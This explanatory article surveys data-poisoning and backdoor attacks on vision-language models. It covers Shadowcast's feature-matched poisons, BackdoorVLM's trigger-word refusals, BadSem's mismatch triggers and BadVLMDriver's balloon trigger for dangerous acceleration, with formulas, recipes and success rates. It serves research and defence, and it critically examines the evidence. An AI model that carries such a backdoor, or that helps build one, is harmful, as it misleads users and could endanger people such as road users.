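# Data poisoning attacks on vision-language models: how manipulated training data can change answers about images

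## What does it mean to poison a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. One common use is visual question answering (VQA), which means answering free-form questions about an image, such as what a warning light on a dashboard means. Developers train these models on very large collections of images with accompanying text, much of which comes from the internet or from other models. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants.

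Data poisoning is older than VLMs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces its first demonstration in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers caused specific misreadings in an image classifier by digitally placing stickers on stop signs in its training pictures. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a poisoner can only make it choose a wrong one. A VLM writes sentences, which widens the range of possible harm. An attacker may want it to refuse to answer, add an advertisement to the end of an otherwise correct answer, or misdescribe the picture in a fluent paragraph.

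### From an image to an answer

Most VLMs that poisoning researchers attack have three parts connected in sequence. One of the simplest is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. One of their examples pairs a photograph of people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park with a question about the type of vehicle.

The photograph first goes through the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numerical features. In LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, the encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each patch.

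A language model cannot use these numbers directly, because it represents words in a different numerical form. A small network between the encoder and the language model, called the projector, converts them. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix $W$, which turned the encoder's output $Z$ into features $H = WZ$. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which still uses LLaVA-1.5 as its baseline, reports that the projector takes in 1,024 numbers for each patch of the photograph and outputs 4,096, the length of a word vector in the language model. Each patch then has the same form as a word.

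The language model then receives the converted patches and the question as one sequence and writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. With $I$ for the image, $x$ for the question and $y$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. For the car-park photograph, a well-trained model assigns a high probability to an answer that begins by naming a black SUV.

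In this design, the language model receives an image's features rather than its pixels. Two pictures with nearly the same features will therefore get nearly the same answer, however different they look to a person. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents a poisoning attack that exploits this property.

### The training stages and their data

The vision encoder is usually trained first, often by a different developer. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced together with a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP learns by contrastive pretraining, which makes the features of matching images and texts more similar and those of mismatched ones less similar. A batch of $N$ pairs supplies $N$ matches and $N^2 - N$ mismatches, so the method needs no labels beyond which text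 appeared with which image.

In the next stage, image-text alignment, the developer joins the encoder to an already trained language model, keeps the weights of both fixed and trains only the projector on captioned pictures. The projector learns to produce features that the language model can use to generate the caption. LLaVA used 595,000 image-caption pairs for this stage, and LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000.

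The third stage, visual instruction tuning, fine-tunes the VLM on triples of image, instruction and desired answer. Liu and colleagues used 158,000 triples for the first LLaVA. People wrote very few of the questions and answers, and a text-only version of GPT-4 generated the rest from existing captions and lists of object positions. LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 triples, with additions including academic question-answering datasets, and all of its data is public. This stage changes both the projector and the language model, but usually not the vision encoder.

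Some developers add preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the form that *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) gives, each training example holds an image $I$, a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a dispreferred answer $y^-$, and training maximises the average of

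$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid I,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I,x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid I,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid I,x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model used for comparison, $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

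Recent models keep this order but use far more data and train more of the network. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the alignment stage used about 67 billion tokens, again training only the projector. The team then trained the whole model, including the vision encoder, on about 2.1 trillion tokens, followed by supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. New models also reuse old public data. The 665,000-example file from LLaVA-1.5 makes up about 3.3 per cent of the 16.81 billion tokens in the fine-tuning mixture of *LoopVL* (2026). Anyone who had altered that file in 2023 would have also altered the training data of models released three years later.

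### What a poisoned subset does to the loss

Instruction tuning works by lowering a number, the loss, that measures how badly the model predicts the answers in its training set $D$. The usual choice is the negative log-likelihood of each answer given its image and question:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(I,x,y)\in D} -\log p_\theta(y \mid I, x)$$

An answer that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. Training adjusts the weights slightly with each batch to reduce the sum.

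Suppose now that the set consists of clean triples $D_c$ and poisoned triples $D_b$. The sum splits in two:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{D_c} -\log p_\theta(y \mid I, x) \; + \sum_{D_b} -\log p_\theta(y \mid I, x)$$

Both terms use the same formula, and the training program has no record of which triple belongs to which term. An attacker who can only supply data still gets the second term, because the developer's own training procedure adds it.

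*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for one family of these attacks, includes a small example with 200 poisoned triples added to 20,000 clean ones. Each triple consists of an image, a question and an answer. A clean triple might contain a street scene, a question about what stands at the kerb, and the answer that it is a red car. In one version of the attack, each poisoned triple contains an equally ordinary photograph, an ordinary question with one made-up word inserted, and the same stock refusal as its answer.

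Before training, the model gives that sentence a tiny probability as a reply to a question about a street, so each of the 200 terms is large. The model can shrink them by learning to refuse only when the made-up word is present. This barely raises the 20,000 clean terms, because no clean question contains the word. Refusing every question would also shrink the 200 terms, but the clean terms would rise steeply. Training selects only for lower loss, so it favors refusing only when the word is present. With the benchmark's settings (batches of 128 triples, two passes through the data), each batch holds on average a little more than one poisoned triple, and each poisoned triple is used twice. This was enough for LLaVA-1.5, which after fine-tuning refused in 100 per cent of tests with the word and in none without it.

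In ordinary training on the pooled file, every triple counts once, so the poison has roughly the weight of its share in the data. With 200 poisoned triples and 20,000 clean ones, that is about 1 per cent. *BackdoorVLM* writes the loss as the average over the clean subset plus $\lambda$ times the average over the poisoned subset, and sets $\lambda$ to 1 for attackers who only supply data. Taken literally, this formula would give the two subsets equal weight, despite their different sizes.

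### The vocabulary of attacks and measurements

The refusal example is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, object or phrase, and it may be in the text, as in this example, in the image, or partly in each.

Trigger-free poisoning changes a model's answers about ordinary, unmodified images of a chosen subject. Xu and colleagues made a VLM describe junk food as healthy. Fendley and colleagues call the trigger in such attacks an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker does nothing to the input at the time of use. A backdoor has no effect until someone gives the model an input containing the trigger, whereas trigger-free poisoning can affect any user who submits a photo of the subject. It should also be harder to teach, at least where the clean data contains accurate descriptions of the same subject, because training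 on those descriptions counteracts the poison. The refusal example used a made-up word, so no clean data counteracted the poison there.

Researchers also sort poisons by what a person would notice on inspection. A poison is clean-label if its image and text appear to match, and dirty-label if they visibly don't, as when a photograph of a car has a caption about a banana. The 200 refusals and their repetition would also look odd to a careful reader. Xu and colleagues argue that clean-label attacks are more practical at the instruction-tuning stage, since developers select that data with more care than the raw web pairs used in pretraining. However, Fendley and colleagues point out that few papers check whether a poison is clean by asking people to label the poisoned examples. Most limit how perceptible the change is and assume that a human label would stay the same.

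The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. In the example, it is 200 out of 20,200, or 0.99 per cent. The same 200 triples would make up 0.03 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's full instruction set, so a rate means little without the size of the set.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended output:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\hat{y}_i)$$

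where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer to the $i$-th of $n$ test inputs and $F$ is a test that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Much depends on $F$. In *BackdoorVLM* a refusal counts only if it matches the stock sentence exactly, while an attack that swaps one concept for another succeeds if the answer says "banana" where it should say "car". Two success rates from different tests are not on one scale. A rate also needs a baseline. When the benchmark tried harmful requests, the original LLaVA-1.5 already passed the test for a successful attack 35.6 per cent of the time, with no poison in it at all. For a backdoor the natural comparison is the same model on the same inputs without the trigger, and for trigger-free poison it is an unpoisoned model on the same pictures.

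Clean utility is how well the poisoned model performs on ordinary benchmarks. Attackers want it to stay high because a visibly worse model invites suspicion. In the refusal example, LLaVA-1.5's score on a standard VQA benchmark fell slightly, from 76.7 to 75.2, but its captioning score rose from 106.1 to about 126, an improvement the poison is unlikely to have caused. The baseline for both scores is the original model before it was fine-tuned on the poisoned dataset, so the comparison mixes the effect of the 200 poisoned triples with that of the 20,000 clean ones. Comparing against a model fine-tuned on only the clean triples would separate the two effects.

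### Who controls the training run

In a data-level attack, the attacker only supplies training examples. In a training-level attack, the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over the finished model. Fendley and colleagues call these "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" respectively, and blame much confusion in the literature on using "poisoning" for both.

A high success rate supports different conclusions for training-level and data-level attacks. A training-level attacker can write a special loss for the poisoned examples, increase their weight $\lambda$, choose which parts of the network to change, and keep training until the backdoor works and the benchmarks look normal. Success then shows that a VLM can carry a backdoor, which should worry people who download models from strangers. It does not show that someone could do the same by planting a few hundred image-text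 pairs on the web, because those pairs must still work after the developer filters and mixes the data and chooses the training settings. The poison rate can also mean different things, because some training-level papers count poisoned training steps, while data-level papers count poisoned examples.

Data-level results also need some care, because the researchers who run these experiments act as the developer too. Fendley and colleagues note that many assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore rehearse the attack beforehand. An attacker can know details of the model without controlling its training. In Xu and colleagues' work, the attacker does not control training but has access to the target model's vision encoder in one of the two settings. That assumption is fair for models with a public encoder, but much less so for closed models.

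Poisoning of either kind changes the model's weights, unlike three attacks on models already in use. The first uses an adversarial image, a picture subtly altered to make a model give a wrong output. The attacker never touches the training data, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a test-time attack. The second hides an instruction in an image or a sound, and the model follows it as though the user had typed it. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) calls this "cross-modal prompt injection". The third plants an entry in a retrieval database. It affects systems that look up documents or pictures before answering, and only while the entry stays in the database.

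## How can matching image-text pairs make a model misread ordinary pictures?

An attacker who wants a VLM to mistake check-engine lights for low-fuel lights could pair photographs of check-engine lights with captions about low fuel, but anyone who looked at those pairs would see the mistake. Shadowcast, an attack that Xu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, is designed to cause the same error with pairs that look correct. Each caption matches the visible picture but not the picture's features, which a person never sees.

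The attacker wants the model to mistake one subject, which Xu and colleagues call the original concept, for another, the destination concept. In the dashboard example, the original concept is the check-engine light and the destination concept is the low-fuel light. The attacker captions photographs of low-fuel lights truthfully, then changes the photographs very slightly so that the vision encoder gives them nearly the features of check-engine lights. A person who inspects the pair sees a low-fuel light and a matching caption. During training, however, the language model receives that caption with features that resemble those of a check-engine light.

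### Writing the caption and changing the image

The attacker produces the caption in two steps. First, an ordinary VLM (LLaVA-1.5 in the experiments) describes the photograph. The description is usually accurate, but it may not mention the destination concept. A description of a nutritious meal might list the ingredients without mentioning health, and training on it would teach the model little about health. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, therefore rewrites the description to stress the concept. One rewritten caption describes a bowl of avocados, tomatoes and courgettes as a healthy meal and lists fibre, vitamins and amino acids among its benefits.

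For the image, let $x_d$ be a photograph of the destination concept, $x_o$ one of the original concept, and $F$ the vision encoder. The attacker looks for a poisoned image $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p}\ \lVert F(x_p)-F(x_o)\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The expression on the left is the distance between the features of the poisoned image and those of the original-concept photograph. The condition on the right limits how much any colour value may differ from its value in the untouched photograph. Xu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, so on the usual scale from 0 to 255 no value changes by more than 8, or about 3 per cent of the range.

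They solve this with projected gradient descent. At each step, a program works out which small change to each pixel would reduce the feature distance, makes that change, and brings any value past the limit back within it. Running 2,000 steps took an average of 86 seconds per image on a single NVIDIA A4000 graphics card, so 50 poisoned images would take a little over an hour.

This kind of feature matching is older than VLMs. Xu and colleagues took it from clean-label attacks on image classifiers, published in 2018 and 2019. Those attacks used labels from a fixed list of classes, so the attacker had no text to write. Xu and colleagues added rewritten captions to adapt the method to models that produce sentences.

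### Why training on the pair changes other answers

A toy model makes the effect easy to follow. Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers for each image. A real low-fuel light has the features $(1, 0)$ and a real check-engine light has $(0, 1)$. Suppose also that the rest of the model has just two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, and answers "low fuel" with probability

$$p = \sigma(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2)$$

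where $h = (h_1, h_2)$ are the image's features and $\sigma$ again gives a value between 0 and 1. Otherwise it answers "check engine". With starting weights of $(3, -3)$, the model is right about both lights with a probability of about 95 per cent.

Now add a poisoned photograph. It looks like a low-fuel light and its caption says "low fuel", but its features are $(0.1, 0.9)$. The model gives the caption's answer a probability of only 8 per cent, so the loss on this example is high, about 2.5. With a learning rate of 1, one training step on an example captioned "low fuel" changes the weights by

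$$w \leftarrow w + (1-p)\,h$$

Here $1-p$ is about 0.92, so the step adds about 0.09 to $w_1$ and 0.83 to $w_2$, the weight that determines the answer for check-engine lights. After five steps the weights are about $(3.35, 0.19)$. The probability that the model calls an unaltered check-engine light "low fuel" has risen from 5 per cent to 55 per cent, although its training included no photographs of check-engine lights. It still answers correctly about real low-fuel lights.

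The caption alone would not have changed the model's answer for check-engine lights. If the same caption accompanies the unaltered photograph, with features $(1, 0)$, the model's output already matches the caption, so the correction is small and falls entirely on $w_1$.

In the toy model, truthful examples of the original concept strongly counteract the poison. Suppose the next training example is a real check-engine light with a correct caption. The training step subtracts $p\,h$ from the weights, which lowers $w_2$ by 0.55 and reduces the probability of a wrong answer from 55 to 41 per cent. This one clean example removes more than the fifth poisoned step added. The attack's success should therefore depend on the number of truthful pictures of the original concept in the clean data, as well as the number of poisons.

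A real VLM has far more features and weights, but its projector and language model also learn only from features. Xu and colleagues kept LLaVA's vision encoder fixed during fine-tuning, so images whose features matched at the start still matched at the end. The Shadowcast experiments do not cover the case where a developer also trains the encoder, as the Qwen team did for Qwen3-VL. That training could make the features of the poisoned images drift away from those of the original concept.

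### The label attacks

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 detailed image descriptions, the same set used to instruction-tune MiniGPT-4, an earlier VLM. They added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs and trained for one pass through the data in batches of 128, which comes to only about 28 weight updates.

The researchers tried four tasks. Two were label attacks, in which the destination concept is a short name. One aimed to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, and the other to make it identify a check-engine light as a low-fuel light. For each concept, the researchers collected about 200 photographs through Google's image search to make the poisons. They tested each poisoned model on 200 other, unaltered photographs of the original concept.

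A label attack succeeded if the answer named the destination concept and did not name the original one. With about 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1 per cent of the data, the success rate passed 60 per cent. With more than 50, it was over 95 per cent for the Trump-to-Biden attack and over 80 per cent for the engine light attack. At 50 poisoned pairs, a training batch contains fewer than two on average, and the model trains on each one once.

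The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one on GQA and VizWiz, two standard VQA benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also attacked a second VLM, MiniGPT-v2, with poisons made for its encoder. They reached success rates above 50 per cent with about 50 poisons.

### The persuasion attacks

In the other two tasks, the destination concept is a claim the model should make, either that junk food is healthy or that playing video games is good for children's physical health. An answer can word either claim in many ways, so Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge each answer. Its judgements matched those of human raters 99 per cent of the time across 270 answers for each task.

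On the video-game task, LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described the games as physically beneficial for about half of the test photographs. A success rate of 75 per cent would therefore mean that the poison had changed only about half of the remaining answers. Xu and colleagues call the clean model neutral and conclude that the attack can also shift a model's answers on subjects where they don't already favour one side. That is a weaker result than reversing a correct answer, which the junk-food task required.

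The sample answers suggest that "persuasion" covers two different effects. When asked whether a hamburger and fries were healthy, one poisoned model said yes and described the food as fresh vegetables, including broccoli, with a protein-rich meat. As in the label attack, the model seems to have mistaken the burger for a healthy meal and then described that meal sensibly. A user could notice this error because the picture shows no broccoli. In one of the video-game examples, the poisoned model recognised the activity and argued that video games improve reflexes and hand-eye coordination, which a user could not identify as manipulated by looking at the picture.

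Eleven people also rated answers from the clean model and from models trained with 50 and 100 poisons, on scales from 1 to 5. The poisoned models' answers remained coherent and mostly relevant to the image. Relevance fell slightly for junk food, which is consistent with those answers mentioning vegetables that weren't in the picture. Xu and colleagues told the raters to ignore whether health claims were true, so the ratings measure fluency and fit with the picture. The study did not measure whether anyone came to believe that the food was healthy.

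The raters did not examine the poisoned training pairs either. The claim that these pairs would escape human inspection is based on the limit on pixel changes and on printed examples. Most of the examples are unremarkable, but one caption describes Biden in a military uniform with a sword and compares him to Napoleon.

*CBV* (2026), which presents a different attack on VLMs, disputes that Shadowcast is clean-label. It uses a stricter definition, under which the attacker starts with an existing dataset and leaves all its text unchanged. Shadowcast meets the usual test, because its images and captions still appear to match, but the attacker has to write new captions. Someone who could replace images in a dataset but could not supply text would therefore be unable to use the method as published.

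### Other models, questions and image processing

In the main experiments, the attacker had the target's own vision encoder. Xu and colleagues also tested the attack without it, by making poisons with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and using them to train LLaVA-1.5. The three models differ in their encoders, in the networks that connect the encoder to the language model, and in their language-model weights. The attack became less effective overall, but success still rose with the number of poisons in every case except junk food with poisons from MiniGPT-v2. The attack probably still worked because a pixel change that misleads one vision model often misleads others, as researchers had already found with adversarial images. An attacker could therefore have some success against a closed model, although this test used only open models from 2023.

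The attack gave broadly similar results across three different prompts for each task, none of which had appeared in fine-tuning. This is expected because the poison changes how the model interprets the picture and does not depend on how the question is worded.

The attack still worked on all four tasks when training included random resizing and cropping, which might have destroyed such small pixel changes. It worked better when the attacker had applied the same operations while making the poisons. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, weakened the attack more, but it remained effective on three of the four tasks. Success rose in most cases when the attacker simulated the compression while making the poisons.

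### A retest that found no effect

The clearest negative result comes from *BackdoorVLM*, the 2025 benchmark behind the refusal example in the previous section. In its tests, Shadowcast had a success rate of 0.0 per cent on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Poisoned samples again made up about 1 per cent of the training data, roughly the share at which Xu and colleagues had reported success rates above 60 per cent.

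The benchmark used different concepts from Shadowcast's original tasks, with poison meant to make the model call a car a banana. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the failure to this choice, on the grounds that Shadowcast was designed for substitutions within similar domains. The original tasks do fit that description, pairing two politicians, two dashboard lights, two kinds of food and two kinds of children's activity. A car and a banana have much less in common, so it may be harder to bring a photograph of one close to the features of the other within the same limit on pixel changes.

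The explanation is plausible, but the benchmark did not test it. It reports neither how close the features came nor what happens with a related pair of concepts under the same settings. The benchmark's settings also differed from those of Xu and colleagues. The images were altered over 1,000 steps instead of 2,000. Fine-tuning updated all the weights of the language model and projector at a tenth of the original learning rate, whereas Xu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The training settings alone are unlikely to be the cause, because a trigger-based attack in the same benchmark produced the same swap of car for banana in LLaVA-1.5 with 70 per cent success.

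The clean data may matter more. The benchmark's 20,000 examples include captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with so many cars that the benchmark's own car pictures come from it. Each truthful description of a car counteracts the poison, as in the toy example. Xu and colleagues do not say how many of their 3,500 clean descriptions were of Donald Trump or a check-engine light, but a small general-purpose set could easily contain very few.

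The benchmark's design may have strengthened this effect. *BackdoorVLM* groups Shadowcast with image-trigger attacks, although *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) classes it as label poisoning, separate from backdoors with triggers. For attacks that substitute one concept for another, the benchmark keeps correctly described pictures of the source concept in the training data, so that the wrong answer appears only when the trigger is present. That suits a backdoor, but Shadowcast has no trigger and has to change answers about every picture of a car, so the correct examples would work directly against it. *BackdoorVLM* describes this practice for the whole category and does not specify whether the Shadowcast run followed it.

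The benchmark's zero result refutes a general claim that a Shadowcast poison rate of about 1 per cent can replace any concept with any other, but not the original results, because the benchmark repeated none of the four original tasks.

### Later trials

A closer repetition came in 2026, from a team that needed poisoned models to test a detection method. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, applied Shadowcast to LLaVA-1.5-7B with 3,439 training examples and four pairs of concepts, following the original configuration. Averaged over the four tasks, success rose steeply with the share of poison:

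| Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.14% | 16.2% |
| 0.28% | 21.9% |
| 0.57% | 48.8% |
| 0.86% | 73.4% |
| 1.42% | 81.4% |
| 2.85% | 88.3% |
| 4.28% | 95.2% |
| 5.71% | 94.5% |

Poisoning probably contributes very little to the lowest figure. If the video-game task starts at 50 per cent and the other three at zero, the average is 12.5 per cent without any poison. From 0.86 per cent upwards, the results agree well with those of Xu and colleagues. This is not an exact test of the original recipe, because Ge and colleagues trained for two passes in batches of 32, which gives about 215 weight updates compared with 28 in the original. Still, a second team found a strong effect with the same model, similar tasks and a training set of about the same size, so the original finding is unlikely to be an accident of one laboratory's setup.

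Results from another training stage suggest that the attack can fail even when the two concepts are closely related. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) tested feature matching on the newer Qwen3-VL-2B as a comparison for their own trigger-free attack on preference tuning. Feature matching succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time on Trump-to-Biden, but only about 2 per cent when the model was supposed to mistake a red car for a blue one or a red traffic light for a green one. A red car and a blue car are more alike than any pair in the original tasks. These low rates do not contradict the results for instruction tuning, because both the model and the training method differ, but they are evidence that similarity does not fully explain when the attack works.

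The largest gap in the evidence is how the size of the clean set affects these attacks. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) still uses the same 3,500 descriptions as the clean data for a new trigger-based attack. LLaVA-1.5's full instruction set is about 190 times as large. If success depends on the share of poisoned examples, the 50 that worked in the small set would correspond to about 9,500 in the full one. If the absolute number matters more, far fewer might be enough, unless the additional clean data contains many accurately described pictures of the original concept. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to run the original tasks with a much larger clean set and vary the number of such pictures, which none of these studies did.

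## How does a hidden trigger make a model give a chosen answer?

A model should learn a backdoor more easily than it learns from Shadowcast's trigger-free poison, because clean data almost never contains the trigger and so does little to counteract the backdoor.

### How the shortcut forms

Another toy model shows how repeated pairing links a trigger to an answer. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer with probability

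$$p = \sigma(b + w\,t)$$

Here $t$ is the strength of the trigger in the features that reach the trainable part of the model, or 0 when there is no trigger. The weight $w$ sets how much the trigger counts, and $b$ is the model's general tendency to give this answer. Suppose $b$ starts at −5 and $w$ at 0, so the model gives the answer 0.7 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 1, a poisoned example adds $1-p$ to $b$ and $(1-p)\,t$ to $w$. A clean example subtracts $p$ from $b$ and does not change $w$, because its $t$ is 0.

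Suppose the model now trains on ten poisoned examples with $t = 1$, each followed by 99 clean ones. Every poisoned example raises both $w$ and $b$. The clean examples bring $b$ back down to about −5 or lower, but they cannot reduce $w$, which climbs to 6.8. By the end, the model gives the attacker's answer 75 per cent of the time with the trigger and 0.3 per cent of the time without it. It has learned a shortcut from the trigger to the answer that ignores the rest of the input.

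A faint trigger is much harder to learn. If the trigger reaches the trainable part at a tenth of that strength, the same training leaves the probability at 0.7 per cent when the trigger is present. The weight grows a tenth as fast, and each unit of weight has a tenth of the effect, so early learning is about a hundred times slower.

The clean examples also help the model respond only to the trigger. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 to recommend a dangerous manoeuvre whenever a football appeared in a street scene. When they trained on poisoned examples alone, the model recommended the manoeuvre for every ordinary street scene too. Adding the clean original of each poisoned example cut the rate for ordinary scenes to about 1 per cent or less, but it also reduced the backdoor's success rate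 from 100 per cent to between 65 and 71 per cent.

### Patches and blended patterns

The simplest visual trigger is a small patch, often called BadNets after the 2017 attack on image classifiers. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it on VQA as a baseline for their own attack. They added 250 poisoned triples to 5,000 clean ones (5 per cent). A poisoned triple might consist of a picture of a bus with a white 20-by-20-pixel square in the bottom right corner, the question "What colour is the bus?", and the attacker's word as the answer.

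Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on each of two datasets, VQAv2 and GQA. The square corner patch succeeded in fewer than 3 per cent of tests on every model. It covers about 0.13 per cent of a 640 by 480 pixel photograph. They suggest that the vision encoder produces nearly the same features with and without the patch, which corresponds to a very small $t$ in the toy model.

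Placing the square at random positions raised the attack's success rate to between 87 and 90 per cent on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, but the attack still failed on LLaVA-1.5. Zhong and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more sensitive to small visual changes. Model strength alone cannot explain the results, because the randomly placed square worked on Qwen2-VL-7B about 80 per cent of the time with VQAv2 but failed with GQA.

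A blended trigger covers the whole picture with a faint second image. One formula describes both kinds:

$$x' = (1-\alpha m)\,x + \alpha m\,\tau$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\tau$ the trigger pattern and $\alpha$ its opacity. The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. A solid patch has $\alpha = 1$ and a small mask, while a blended trigger has a lower $\alpha$ and a mask that covers the whole picture.

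Zhong and colleagues blended a picture of a bomb into each poisoned image with $\alpha = 0.4$. A user could then ask what colour the bus was in an image with this overlay and get the attacker's word instead. This worked in 98 to 100 per cent of tests on all four models, with the same data and poison ratio. Anyone looking at the picture can see the bomb, which is a drawback for the attacker.

To set off either trigger, the attacker needs to control the image file but not the question. The attacker might be the user, or someone whose pictures other people submit, such as a seller whose product photos a shopping assistant processes.

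### Objects in the scene

An ordinary object can serve as a trigger without anyone editing the image file. Ni and colleagues' BadVLMDriver attack targets VLMs that advise self-driving cars. The model is told that it is driving and asked for the safe action. If someone in view is holding a red balloon, the backdoored model recommends sudden acceleration.

Ni and colleagues used an image-editing model to add the trigger object to existing road photographs, because photographing balloons on hundreds of streets would be slow. They asked the unpoisoned VLM what to do in each edited scene, then had a language model rewrite its answer to recommend the dangerous action while still mentioning details of the scene. Using a single fixed sentence as the answer for every scene worked less well. With the football trigger, it led the model to recommend the dangerous action in 65 to 83 per cent of ordinary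 scenes, even when the training data included the clean originals.

The training set contained 3,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, made from images in the nuScenes driving dataset. The table gives the results for sudden acceleration on 1,000 other nuScenes images. "False attacks" are cases where the model recommends sudden acceleration when the object is absent.

| Trigger object | LLaVA-1.5: success | LLaVA-1.5: false attacks | MiniGPT-4: success | MiniGPT-4: false attacks |
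|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 87.6% | 1.6% | 66.8% | 0.0% |
| Balloon | 89.5% | 1.1% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Football | 65.2% | 0.5% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| Rose | 70.1% | 1.8% | 60.7% | 0.3% |
| Fire hydrant | 57.8% | 2.1% | 64.7% | 0.0% |

The same editing process produced the triggered images for training and for this test, so the model could have learned traces of the editing instead of the object. That is unlikely for the balloon, because the poisoned LLaVA-1.5 also recommended sudden acceleration 92 per cent of the time on 100 real photographs of people holding balloons. The attack failed more often in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

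The car's system supplies the question, so anyone who can place the trigger object on a street can set off this backdoor. A child carrying a balloon can also set it off by accident.

BadVLMDriver is closer to training-level attacks such as TrojVLM, although *BackdoorVLM* classes it as a data-level attack. The attacker Ni and colleagues describe is a company that supplies the finished model. It runs the fine-tuning and sets the relative weight of poisoned and clean examples in the loss. It also poisons half of the training examples, far more than an outsider could expect to slip into a large dataset.

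### A mismatch between picture and question

The trigger can also be a contradiction between the image and the text. In BadSem, the main attack that Zhong and colleagues propose, the model gives the attacker's word when a question mentions something that conflicts with the picture. For example, the model answers normally when someone asks about a red bus and the bus is red, but it gives the attacker's word if the question mentions something red and the picture shows a white curtain. Neither the picture nor the question looks suspicious by itself.

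To make the poison, Zhong and colleagues selected VQA questions containing a colour word or the name of a common animal, vehicle or food. In the text version, a program replaces that word with another from the same group, such as "cake" for "pizza". In the image version, the question stays the same and software recolours or replaces the object in the picture. Three VLMs then check whether the picture still contains the colour or object in the question, and the attack uses the altered pair only if at least two of them answer no.

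With the same four models and the 5 per cent ratio, the text version succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of tests and the image version in 91 to 99 per cent. With only 50 poisoned examples, the text version with swapped objects still succeeded in 89 to 96 per cent of tests on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2-VL-7B.

These rates overstate how often a single attempt works, because Zhong and colleagues try several mismatches for each picture and question and count a success if any of them works. If each attempt independently worked half the time, at least one of five would succeed 97 per cent of the time. They also report a stricter rate that counts every attempt separately, and it rises with the share of poisoned data.

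The model seems to learn the contradiction between question and picture, not just the words. In tests with 2 per cent poisoned data, models trained on the object versions of the attack gave the attacker's word for at most 1.1 per cent of questions that matched their pictures. The colour versions caused more of these errors, with a worst case of 6.8 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

A person who controls the question can trigger BadSem by misnaming something in the picture. Someone who controls only the image has to anticipate what the user will ask. A user might also trigger the backdoor by accident, for example by calling a truck a car or, if colour-blind, by naming the wrong colour. Zhong and colleagues present these accidents as realistic ways for the attack to occur. Such mistakes also make the backdoor easier to discover, since a developer who tests the model on questions with false premises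 would probably find it.

### A trigger split between image and question

An attacker can reduce such accidents by requiring two triggers at once. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues introduced this idea in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021), before instruction-tuned VLMs existed. In their main example, the model answers "wallet" to any question about any picture if the image has a small patch at its centre and the question begins with the word "consider".

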